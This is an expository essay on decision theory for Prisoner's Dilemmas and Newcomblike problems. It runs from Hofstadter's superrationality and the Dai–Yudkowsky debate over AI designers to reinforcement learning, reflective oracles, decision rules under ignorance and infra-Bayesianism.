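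More than 2,000 people entered. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million, and 14 asked for a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Others defined numbers so elaborately that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest, and the prize was effectively zero.

The lottery is weaker evidence about ordinary opponents than it may seem. Readers who rolled a die and stayed out went uncounted unless they wrote to say so, as a few did. One enormous entry was also enough to ruin the prize for everyone, whereas an agent in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma needs only a large enough share of possible opponents to be superrational.

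Doubt about the other players can also stop people who understand the argument from cooperating. The mathematician Bob Wolf, one of Hofstadter's defectors, proposed a game in which each of 20 people can push a button and receive $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is better only if the chance that all 19 others refrain is above 1/10. If their choices are independent, that requires each of them to refrain with a probability of at least 0.89.

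Hofstadter would refrain, but Wolf said he would push even if the others were all logicians. Hofstadter describes how a player might come to push. The player first worries that one person might waver, then realises that everyone has probably had the same worry, which makes pushing more likely and the worry more reasonable. He calls this "reverberant doubt" and says that quick thinkers may fall into it sooner than slow ones.

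### Two designers with hidden code

A LessWrong commenter later suggested that Hofstadter couldn't make a convincing case because he was writing about humans, whose ways of deciding may not be similar enough. The argument looks stronger for computer programs that know each other's code. In 2009 Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a case in which two designers' AIs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing each other's code.

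Yudkowsky was developing timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Dai doubted that a designer should use it here. He thought the two designers' minds weren't logically related, so each designer would do better with an AI that defects.

Yudkowsky thought this argument contradicted itself, because Dai had used one line of reasoning to predict every designer's decision and then called those decisions independent. Yudkowsky agreed that they were physically independent, but said they were extremely dependent logically. He also denied that his theory favoured cooperation as such. An agent using it would cooperate only if doing so made the opponent's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs, which amounts to comparing q_C with q_D. It would defect against an opponent whose choice was logically independent of its own.

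Dai replied that he was assuming agents who couldn't know or guess each other's code. For example, two AIs from different planets might meet in space, and either could fake evidence about how it worked. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who predicts that the other side will defect is already guessing what its code will output. He argued that if three dealings between alien civilisations all ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the same in a fourth. Since nothing physical connects these cases, the expectation must rest on different species reasoning in similar ways.

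This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can guess anything about a hidden program, but predicting an opponent is different from being correlated with it. Suppose an agent has watched 100 strangers play and seen 80 cooperate. It may put the chance that the next one cooperates at 0.8, whatever it does. Cooperating is then worth 2.4 and defecting 4.2. The similarity among the strangers helps to justify cooperation only if the agent also reasons like them.

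### The designer with a brain lesion

Dai then tried to reduce Yudkowsky's position to absurdity. He imagined that all skilled designers build cooperators, except for one with a brain lesion that makes him choose defection without harming his ability to build AIs. That designer would take everyone else's money, or his AI would take over the world.

One participant replied that this man just got lucky. Nobody can copy his success by giving themselves a lesion, because that would be a decision to defect, and others who reason the same way would make the same decision. Yudkowsky added that the lesion had to be rare and unpredictable. If other designers could foresee it, their AIs would defect against his AI, and if enough designers had the lesion, AIs that used timeless decision theory would also defect against each other.

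Suppose that a share *e* of designers have the lesion and the rest all decide as the agent does. The agent's q_C is 1 − *e* and its q_D is 0, so with the usual payoffs it should cooperate as long as *e* is below 2/3. A designer with the lesion still does better. If *e* is 0.01, his AI averages 4.96 and a healthy designer's AI averages 2.97. Dai made the more general point that in any one world, an AI that always defects does at least as well as one that uses timeless decision theory, if opponents can't tell them apart. But a world full of defectors does worse than a world full of AIs that use timeless decision theory.

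### Dai's argument from the share of like-minded agents

Dai wasn't satisfied with the lesion example, so he set out his reasoning in 11 steps. He began by claiming that timeless decision theory could not have evolved. Until a few years earlier, he argued, almost everyone had used some other decision procedure, one that defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Some people might switch when they learned of the theory. If it was public knowledge that enough members of a group had switched, then those who had switched should cooperate with anyone in the group.

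How many people must switch depends on how much harm the remaining defectors can do. With the usual payoffs, the share must exceed 1/3 if everyone else always defects. But Dai pointed out that defectors might use their winnings to reproduce or gather resources. The required share would then be close to 1, because even a single defector could start a chain reaction that ended with defectors holding everything.

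A simple model shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 90% of agents have switched, nobody can tell who has, and each group grows in proportion to its average payoff. Those who switched get 2.7 each and the defectors get 4.6. Over the next five generations, the share that has switched falls to 84%, 75%, 63%, 48% and then 31%. Since 31% is below 1/3, those who switched should then start defecting too.

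Dai doubted that nearly all AI designers would switch to timeless decision theory. Designers would build AIs that make decisions the way the designers do, and an AI using the theory could not tell which others used it. It would cooperate when the gains were large and the possible damage small, and AIs that always defected would do somewhat better. If it met an alien species' AI, it would have to estimate what share of AI builders in the universe used the theory. Dai thought this share was low, so both AIs would probably defect.

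Yudkowsky accepted steps three through nine, which begin with people switching and end with defectors doing better. He also agreed that the theory hadn't evolved, but thought agents with many different starting points would come to adopt it. He was content to let the AIs calculate the exact share.

Dai didn't see why an agent that always defects would adopt timeless decision theory. Such an agent gains nothing by switching unless it can prove that it has switched, because an opponent that can't tell will act the same either way. Yudkowsky conceded this for agents that strictly follow causal decision theory. If such an agent rewrote itself at 7 a.m., it would use timeless decision theory only against opponents that looked at its code after 7. He thought human designers, who aren't strict causal theorists, would find it silly to treat an opponent differently because it had looked at 6:59.

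Another participant questioned whether two agents would cooperate even if they knew that both used the theory. One might cooperate for certain while the other defected half the time. Their expected payoffs would be 1.5 and 4 respectively, which both would still prefer to mutual defection. The agents therefore still face a bargaining problem even though they reason the same way. I expect this to matter less in a symmetric game, since reasoning that is the same for both players gives no basis for choosing which of them accepts the smaller payoff.

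### A dependence too small to use

Dai later specified more carefully whose choices his own might be evidence about. Some species might find Yudkowsky's view obvious and build AIs that use timeless decision theory, while others might find Dai's view obvious and build defectors. In a third group of species, which includes humans, individuals disagree, and some have no strong intuition and try to settle the matter by formal argument. The choice of someone in this last position is mainly evidence about others in it. If such individuals are rare in the universe, a decision by one of them to build a cooperator hardly changes how often others will cooperate with that AI.

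He then noticed that intuitions might also come from similar unconscious computations, so there could be a weaker correlation with everyone else. But he found the subject hard to think about and asked whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation.

Neither side claimed to have such a theory. One participant in the 2009 discussion argued that merely knowing an opponent exists creates some logical dependence, but admitted that how to use such a tiny dependence was another question. In a later LessWrong exchange, a commenter guessed that the connection between any two living humans in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma was negligible. The commenter also asked whether anyone had worked out how strongly to connect agents that are similar but not identical, and was told that nobody had.

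So Yudkowsky is probably right that two designers' choices aren't perfectly independent, but Dai can still be right that both should build defectors, because with the usual payoffs a weak dependence isn't enough to favour cooperation.

### Learning from past games

An agent that can't work out by reasoning how an opponent will respond might estimate this from past games. In a single game, the agent sees only how the opponent responds to the move the agent made. To estimate the responses to both moves, it needs to play many opponents that it has reason to think are alike, cooperating with some and defecting against others. If 35 of the 50 opponents it cooperated with also cooperated, and 10 of the 50 it defected against cooperated, it can estimate the probability that such an opponent cooperates as 0.7 when the agent cooperates (q_C) and 0.2 when the agent defects (q_D).

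These estimates can mislead if the agent chose its moves based on clues about its opponents. Suppose half of all opponents always cooperate and half always defect, so none of them respond to the agent's move. The agent can guess an opponent's type from its manner with 80% accuracy, and it cooperates only with those that seem friendly. In its records, 80% of the opponents it cooperated with cooperated, compared with 20% of those it defected against. Opponents' moves therefore seem to depend strongly on its own, and cooperation looks better because it averaged 2.4 when it cooperated and 1.8 when it defected. It would have averaged 3 by always defecting.

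The agent could correct this by comparing opponents that seemed equally friendly, if it had recorded everything that influenced its choice. Choosing moves at random is simpler, but an opponent that tries to predict the agent can't foresee random moves. For this reason, Garrabrant's exploring agent learned to defect against an imitator.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with self-driving cars. In an experiment, a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way, and careful driving appears better because it reduces accidents. The manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. The experiment correctly measured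 what happens when a car drives carefully today, but not what happens when everyone knows that it always will.

### When the opponent responds to the policy

Bell and colleagues study this difference in value-based learners, a common kind of learning program. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's problems, the reward depends on both the action taken and the learner's policy, meaning the probability with which it chooses each action.

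In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not its actual choice. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, taking one box pays 10*p* on average and taking both pays 10*p* + 5. At every value of *p*, the learner finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more, so it takes both more often. As *p* falls to 0, its average reward falls to 5, whereas it would have received 10 if it had always taken one box.

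The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent follows the learner's policy but randomises separately. When both cooperate with probability *p*, the learner's records show an average payoff of 3*p* for cooperating and 1 + 4*p* for defecting. Defecting always looks better, so the learner moves towards always defecting and ends up with 1 instead of 3. Its estimates of q_C and q_D, both *p*, are correct for a single move under the current policy, but they don't show that changing the policy would change *p* for both players.

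Bell and colleagues prove that any value-based learner that keeps exploring, forms accurate estimates and settles on a policy must settle on a ratifiable one, meaning that each action it takes is at least as good as any other while the learner follows that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it, so the only ratifiable policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect.

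If the learner stops exploring, it could also settle on always cooperating, because it no longer has records that make defection look better. Some learners never settle on a policy. In one of the paper's examples, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find him, based on the man's policy. The best policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always favours the city with the higher estimate can't do that, so it never settles.

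*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes an earlier experiment with a seemingly more encouraging result. Basic learning programs faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and learned to take the action with the highest expected utility. The two results needn't conflict. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy. Similarly, if an opponent matches 90% of the agent's moves, including its random ones, the agent's records will approach 0.9 for q_C and 0.1 for q_D, and the agent will learn to cooperate.

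Before an agent relies on its records, it needs to know whether its opponents respond to its move or to its policy. If they respond to its policy, it should compare whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the work of Bell and colleagues. It also tests, on small Newcomb-like problems, a program that plans using the lowest expected payoff among the possibilities it considers. Comparing policies by experience is slow because the agent has to follow each one long enough for its opponents to adjust. If a policy invites exploitation, the agent takes the losses throughout the trial.

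### Learning one opponent over many rounds

If the agent plays the same opponent repeatedly, a single pair of probabilities is no longer enough, because the opponent's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent can instead list the policies the opponent might be following, give each a probability, and update those probabilities as the game goes on. By Bayes' theorem, a policy that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0, whatever the opponent does.

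*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that shows when this kind of learning works. The result concerns players in an infinitely repeated game who each give some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are actually following, which is called a "grain of truth". If each player also chooses the best policy given its beliefs, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone.

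Leike and colleagues illustrate the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each possible policy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. One policy has no set round and defects only if the opponent does. An agent that considers only these policies does best by cooperating until it thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and then defecting forever. This is itself one of the policies considered, so two such agents have a grain of truth about each other. They end up either cooperating forever or both defecting forever after some round.

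The condition is easy to break. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the agent's best policy is no longer on the list. For example, it may now be worth cooperating again after a defection to see whether the opponent will return to cooperation, and none of the original policies cooperates again after a defection. If the opponent is doing the same kind of calculation, the agent has given the opponent's real policy a probability of 0.

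Making the list longer doesn't easily solve the problem. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. When two such agents play each other, each is part of the other's environment, and they can't both be more powerful than the other. The paper cites impossibility results by John Nachbar (1997, 2005) and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), which identify properties that a set of policies can't have all at once if it is to provide a grain of truth.

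### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

To get around this, Leike and colleagues give every agent access to a "reflective oracle". An agent can name a program, an input and a number, and ask whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above that number. The program may also consult the oracle, which seems to allow a paradox, because a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer.

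The oracle avoids the paradox because it can answer at random when the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the number in the question. If the oracle answers 1 half the time, the contrary program outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are acceptable. The oracle can also answer at random in some cases where the program never outputs anything.

The policies that agents can compute with this oracle include every ordinary computable policy. They also include the best policy for an agent that is unsure which of these policies its opponent is using, so these agents can have a grain of truth about each other. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one with answers that get closer as it runs. As with logical induction, there is no way to know how long the program must run before its answers are close enough.

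The agents may also not know the rules of the game. In that case, a Bayesian agent can fail to learn the best policy even with a grain of truth, because it may be unwilling to test an action that could cause a permanent loss. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all agents do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

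*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends these results by describing a set of policies with a grain of truth for any computable game. Programs can approximate every policy in the set in the same sense. The set includes policies that converge to an approximate equilibrium even when the players don't know the game. The same methods give an agent consistent beliefs about its own policy, which is useful when it has to predict itself as well as its opponent.

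These results show that two agents can learn about each other without either needing to be more powerful. An agent can't use them to predict what will happen in the first round, which is the only round in a one-shot game. They also don't favour cooperation, since permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated game too.

Even in a long game, an agent may never learn how its opponent would respond to defection. Suppose the opponent has cooperated so far, and the agent values each round at 90% of the one before. The agent thinks the opponent will either cooperate forever whatever happens or defect forever after a single defection. Cooperating forever is worth 30 to the agent. Defecting is worth 50 if the opponent tolerates it and 14 if the opponent retaliates, so the agent should defect only if it thinks the probability of retaliation is below about 0.56. If its initial estimate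 is 0.6, it will always cooperate. Both kinds of opponent respond to cooperation in the same way, so its estimate will stay at 0.6 even if the opponent would never retaliate.

### Why people cooperate

An agent facing a person can use evidence of what people have done in similar games, but a cooperation rate alone is little evidence of how their choices would vary with the agent's. The cooperators among Hofstadter's friends had different reasons. Chris Morgan decided he couldn't anticipate the others and tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 from cooperating than $10 from defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international journal.

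These three all cooperated, but not because they thought their own choices were evidence about the others' choices. Dennett and Brenner also cared about something besides the money, although Hofstadter had asked the players to win as much as possible. If an agent's opponent is like them, q_C and q_D are both close to 1, and the agent will get about 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in his debate with Dai. People have one impulse to cooperate because someone might catch them defecting, and another because cooperating is honourable, even when nobody is looking. He thought designers shouldn't make an AI cooperate with strangers out of a human sense of honour. Such an AI would cooperate whether or not the other side's cooperation depended on its own, so an opponent using timeless decision theory would defect against it.

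People may cooperate because they think others can detect their intentions. Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, meaning that if one player changes strategy, the others' strategies stay the same. In *Translucent Players* (2014), Capraro and Halpern drop this assumption, following earlier work by Halpern and Pass and by Salcedo. A translucent player believes that the other player may detect a change of strategy and react to it in the same game.

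Suppose Ann intends to cooperate and thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *k*. She also thinks that if she switched to defection, Bob would notice with probability *t* and defect too. Her q_C is *k* and her q_D is *k*(1 − *t*). If she is certain that Bob will cooperate when he notices nothing (*k* = 1), the usual payoffs favour cooperation when *t* is above 1/2. If *k* is 0.8, *t* must be above about 0.56. If *k* is 1/3 or less, she should defect even if she is sure he would notice.

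Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry such beliefs from everyday life into laboratory experiments. In everyday life, a change of plan often affects how others react, either later or at once through small signs. The beliefs are "arguably inappropriate" in the experiments, where anonymous players interact over computers. The paper also uses this idea to interpret findings about eyes, which may make people feel more translucent.

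The 2016 version of *Translucent Players* defines an equilibrium for translucent players. Every Nash equilibrium is also a translucent equilibrium, but some outcomes can't be equilibria whatever the players believe about leaks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can't cooperate in equilibrium while the other defects. The cooperator gets 0 and would get 1 by defecting, and being noticed can't make the cooperator worse off because the other player is already defecting. The paper's main argument doesn't rely on this equilibrium, which requires strong assumptions about what players believe about each other's rationality.

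Translucency gives a person a reason to think that q_C is higher than q_D, but the person may be wrong. An agent playing against Ann shouldn't adopt her beliefs about leaks. If it plays over a computer and she can't detect its intentions, her belief that she might be found out makes her more likely to cooperate whichever move the agent makes. With the usual payoffs, that increases what the agent gains by defecting. The agent has a reason to cooperate only if Ann can detect its intentions or her choice depends on its choice in some other way.

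## Choosing with no probabilities at all

An agent may be able to list its opponent's possible responses but have no evidence about how common each one is. Since the 1940s, economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing in this position. None requires the agent to estimate a probability, but they don't all lead to the same move.

Two games are enough to show the differences. The first is the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the second, which I'll call the favour game, each player can pay 1 to give the other 10, so T = 10, R = 9, P = 0 and S = −1. The table gives the agent's payoffs against the four response types.

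| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Matches | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual game: cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Usual game: defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Favour game: cooperate** | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| **Favour game: defect** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

### Four rules

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for statistical decisions, is to choose the move whose worst possible payoff is highest.

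Hurwicz's rule also looks at the best payoff. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, published it in a series of short notes in 1951. The agent picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express its pessimism, and gives each move the value

α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff).

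If α is 1, this is maximin.

Minimax regret, which Sinn (1980) credits to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage, is a rule for choosing the move whose largest possible regret is smaller. Regret is the payoff the agent loses by not having known its opponent's type. In the usual game, cooperating with an unconditional cooperator yields 3 when defecting would have yielded 5, so the regret is 2.

Equal weighting treats every type on the list as equally likely and compares the average payoffs.

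Each cell in the next table gives the value for cooperating and then the value for defecting. Hurwicz's rule uses an α of 1/2. Higher numbers are better for every rule except minimax regret, where lower numbers are better.

| Rule | Usual game, all four types | Usual game, no reverser | Favour game, all four types | Favour game, no reverser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0, 1: defect | 0, 1: defect | −1, 0: defect | −1, 0: defect |
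| Hurwicz | 1.5, 3: defect | 1.5, 3: defect | 4, 5: defect | 4, 5: defect |
| Minimax regret | 5, 2: defect | 2, 2: tie | 11, 9: defect | 1, 9: cooperate |
| Equal weighting | 1.5, 3: defect | 2, 2.33: defect | 4, 5: defect | 5.67, 3.33: cooperate |

Maximin leads to defection in all four columns, and so does Hurwicz's rule for any α. Defecting has the better worst payoff because P is greater than S, and the better best payoff because T is greater than R. The size of the gain from mutual cooperation makes no difference. If P in the favour game were −0.99 instead of 0, a maximin agent would still defect, giving up a possible payoff of 9 to avoid losing a further 0.01.

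The other two rules do depend on the size of the gain, but only if the agent leaves out the reverser. Cooperating with a reverser in the favour game yields −1 when defecting would have yielded 10, and this regret of 11 is larger than any regret from defecting.

An agent using minimax regret can do better by randomising, provided that opponents respond to the move it actually makes. With all four types on the list, cooperating with probability 0.45 in the favour game limits the largest expected regret to 4.95, compared with 9 for defecting for certain. Without the reverser, the best probability of cooperating is 0.9. Randomising doesn't help a maximin agent, since any chance of cooperating lowers its payoff against an unconditional defector.

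### Choosing the list

Leaving the reverser off the agent's list is a judgement about likelihood, as is the flat prior over response types, so the list partly takes the place of probabilities.

A shorter list of possible opponents favours cooperation more strongly. If the agent thinks its opponent must be either a matcher or an unconditional defector, it cooperates under both minimax regret and equal weighting, even in the usual game. It also cooperates under Hurwicz's rule if α is below 2/3, because defecting now yields 1 for certain while cooperating might yield 3. Hofstadter's claim that rational players must choose alike leaves only the matcher on the list, and the agent then cooperates under every rule, including maximin.

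Under equal weighting, the agent's choice also depends on how finely it divides its list of opponent types. In the usual game without a reverser, it defects, because defecting has an average payoff of 2.33 and cooperating has an average of 2. But if the agent lists matchers as two types, copies of itself and strangers that have predicted its move, cooperating averages 2.25 and defecting averages 2. It then cooperates, although it has learned nothing about its opponent.

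*Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) objects to weighting all possibilities equally because splitting one possibility into two duplicates can change which option the rule recommends. A defender can reasonably reply that an agent should divide its list into possibilities that are equally likely, but an agent that can do this isn't completely ignorant.

Kenneth Arrow, building on Hurwicz's work, showed in 1953 that a decision rule that ignores duplicates and meets a few other conditions can consider only the worst and best payoff of each option. No such rule can favour cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the list of possible opponents includes one who always cooperates and one who always defects, because defecting then has both the higher worst payoff and the higher best payoff.

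### Milnor's conditions

In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1954) sets out ten conditions that a good rule for choosing under complete ignorance should meet. Most seem harmless taken alone, but he finds that no rule, including the four above, meets them all.

Equal weighting fails the condition about duplicates. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule fail the condition that a bonus the agent receives whichever move it makes shouldn't affect its choice. Suppose that, in the usual game without a reverser, the agent gets 3 extra points if its opponent is an unconditional defector. Cooperating then earns 3 points against every type, while defecting earns 5, 4 or 1, depending on the type. A maximin agent switches to cooperation, even though the bonus is the same for both moves. Another fault of Hurwicz's rule is that it can rate two options as equally good but a coin toss between them as worse.

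Minimax regret handles bonuses correctly, but adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose the favour game without a reverser has a third move, an accusation that pays 12 against an unconditional defector and −10 against anyone else. Against an unconditional defector, cooperating now has a regret of 13 and defecting has a regret of 12. Accusing has a possible regret of 20, so the agent defects, whereas it would have cooperated if accusing had been impossible.

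It takes only six of the conditions to produce a contradiction. The rule must

- rank all the options consistently
- ignore how the options and states are labelled
- prefer an option that pays more in every state
- keep its ranking of two options when others become available
- ignore bonuses that don't depend on the choice
- ignore duplicate states.

If two options pay (1, 0) and (0, 1) in two possible states, they differ only in their labels, so the rule must rank them equally. Duplicating the second state turns them into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Subtracting 1 from both options in each of the last two states gives (1, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 0), which the rule must still rank equally.

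The rule must therefore be indifferent to any change that adds 1 in one of three states and subtracts 1 in the other two. Making this change three times, adding 1 in a different state each time, turns (0, 0, 0) into (−1, −1, −1). The rule has to treat these as equally good, even though (−1, −1, −1) is worse in every state.

An agent therefore has to give up one of the conditions. The condition about duplicates seems the easiest to drop when the opponent is unknown, because it prevents the agent from giving many separate ways of matching more weight than one. But without it, the agent needs some reason for dividing its list one way rather than another.

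### A range of probabilities

Few agents are completely ignorant. An agent might know that between a fifth and three-fifths of opponents match, but not know enough to pick a number in that range. It can then keep a set of probability distributions instead of choosing one.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People can bet $100 on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many people are indifferent between the colours but prefer a bet on the known urn to a bet on the unknown one. No single probability fits these preferences, because they imply that black and red each have a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, while the two probabilities must sum to 1.

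In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people have too little information about the unknown urn to form a single prior, so they consider a set of several. They value each bet at its lowest expected utility across that set, then choose the bet with the highest value. This rule, called maxmin expected utility, reduces to ordinary expected utility when the set contains one distribution and to Wald's maximin when it contains every distribution.

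Their theorem identifies the preferences that fit this rule. Besides standard conditions, such as ranking all options consistently and preferring whatever is better in every state, it has two more distinctive ones. First, the agent's preference between two options must not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure payoff. Second, if the agent is indifferent between two options, it must consider a random choice between them at least as good as either. A person facing Ellsberg's unknown urn has a reason to like such a random choice, because tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning, whatever is in the urn.

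An agent that meets the conditions behaves as if it had a utility function and a set of distributions, and judged each option by its minimum expected utility over that set. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine the set uniquely.

To apply this to the usual game, let *m* be the probability that the opponent is the kind that matches the agent's move. The agent has a range for *m*, but must also assume how other opponents behave. If they always defect, cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting is worth 1. If they toss a fair coin, cooperating is worth 1.5 + 1.5*m* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*m*. The table shows the lowest value of each move as the range widens around 0.4, with the value for cooperating listed first.

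| Range for *m* | Others always defect | Others toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 exactly | 1.2, 1: cooperate | 2.1, 2.2: defect |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.9, 1: defect | 1.95, 2: defect |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6, 1: defect | 1.8, 1.8: tie |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3, 1: defect | 1.65, 1.6: cooperate |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0, 1: defect | 1.5, 1.4: cooperate |

A less certain agent has more reason to defect if the opponents who aren't matchers always defect, and more reason to cooperate if they toss coins. Against a mixture of matchers and coin-tossers, cooperating goes worst when there are few matchers, but defecting goes worst when there are many, because a matcher punishes defection while a coin-tosser often rewards it. Widening the range of possible proportions of matchers makes both worst cases worse, but the worst case for defecting worsens faster.

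Even an agent that always considers the worst case won't necessarily become more inclined to defect as it becomes less certain. Whether it does depends on which opponents its set of distributions allows.

The agent can also hedge by randomizing its move, as it could by tossing a coin over Ellsberg's urn. If it cooperates with probability 4/7 against the mixture of matchers and coin-tossers, its expected payoff is about 2.14 for every value of *m*. When the range of possible values of *m* extends on both sides of 3/7, this guarantees a higher expected payoff than either move alone.

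### Infra-Bayesianism

Maxmin expected utility was designed for uncertainty about a state of the world that the agent's actions don't affect. An opponent, however, may respond to the agent's policy. It may also be too complex for the agent to model completely, as in the repeated games where Leike and colleagues needed a reflective oracle to give each player a grain of truth.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with both problems. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a way to reason when the true environment is missing from the agent's prior. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify how often an opponent matches but not in which rounds. The agent assumes whatever the hypothesis leaves open will turn out as badly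 as possible.

An ordinary set of distributions can cause trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose a lamp will turn green or red with equal probability. If it turns green, the agent plays the usual game. If it turns red, the agent instead gets a fixed payment, which is 0 if the opponent matches and 4 if the opponent always defects. The agent can't say which kind of opponent is more likely.

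Before the lamp turns on, planning to cooperate on green is worth 1.5 if the opponent matches and 2 if it defects. Planning to defect on green is worth 0.5 if the opponent matches and 2.5 if it defects. The agent plans to cooperate because the worst case is then 1.5 rather than 0.5. But if the lamp turns green and the agent now considers only the green case, the worst case is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects instead.

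An infra-Bayesian agent remembers what each hypothesis would have paid on red. Its beliefs are a set of pairs, each consisting of a scaled probability distribution, λμ, and a fixed amount, *b*. A pair values a payoff function *f* at

λE_μ[*f*] + *b*,

where E_μ[*f*] is the expected payoff under μ, and the agent uses the lowest value in the set. When the lamp turns green, λ becomes 1/2 for both hypotheses. The value of the red branch goes into *b*, which is 0 if the opponent matches and 2 if it defects. The worst cases are still 1.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so the agent keeps to its plan. Wei Dai's agent similarly gives weight to the branch of the coin toss that didn't happen, and Diffractor says that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to an implementation of updateless decision theory.

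### Opponents that respond to the policy

Kosoy told the research podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and bets like Dai's. One method is the "Nirvana trick". Against an exact copy, the agent considers one world in which the copy cooperates and one in which it defects, and treats its payoff as infinite if its own move differs from the copy's. Cooperating then yields 3 or infinity, and defecting yields 1 or infinity. The agent chooses the move with the better worst case, so it cooperates.

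The infinite payoff gives the desired answer without any claim that the agent's move affects its copy. But an evidential agent makes the same choice if it is certain that its copy will match its move, because it assigns zero probability to a mismatch. The infinite payoff is another way to express that certainty. Someone still has to decide which combinations of moves are impossible, and an agent facing a stranger doesn't know which ones are.

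The infra-Bayesian program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* handles policies more directly, by letting its set of beliefs depend on the policy it is evaluating. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10. The program follows the best policy when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is to take only the opaque box. However, the program was given the payoffs and the accuracy, and any agent that compared whole policies with the same information would do as well, so the test doesn't show that worst-case reasoning helps.

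Another of the paper's experiments shows the benefits and drawbacks of the infra-Bayesian program more clearly. The program chooses repeatedly between two levers, one of which pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with a Bayesian program that always picks the lever with the higher expected payoff. Regret is the expected loss compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

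| Share of worlds that are risky | Program | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

Caution protects the program from a badly wrong prior, but a Bayesian with an accurate prior does at least as well in both settings, and much better when most worlds are safe.

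### Learning with an incomplete hypothesis

Later work studies how quickly an agent can learn when its hypotheses don't fully specify the probabilities. Kosoy studied this in 2024 for repeated choices with imprecise results, a setting she and Appel renamed "robust bandits" in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). In the setup described in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every option. One hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which. In each round the agent picks an option, and an adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option.

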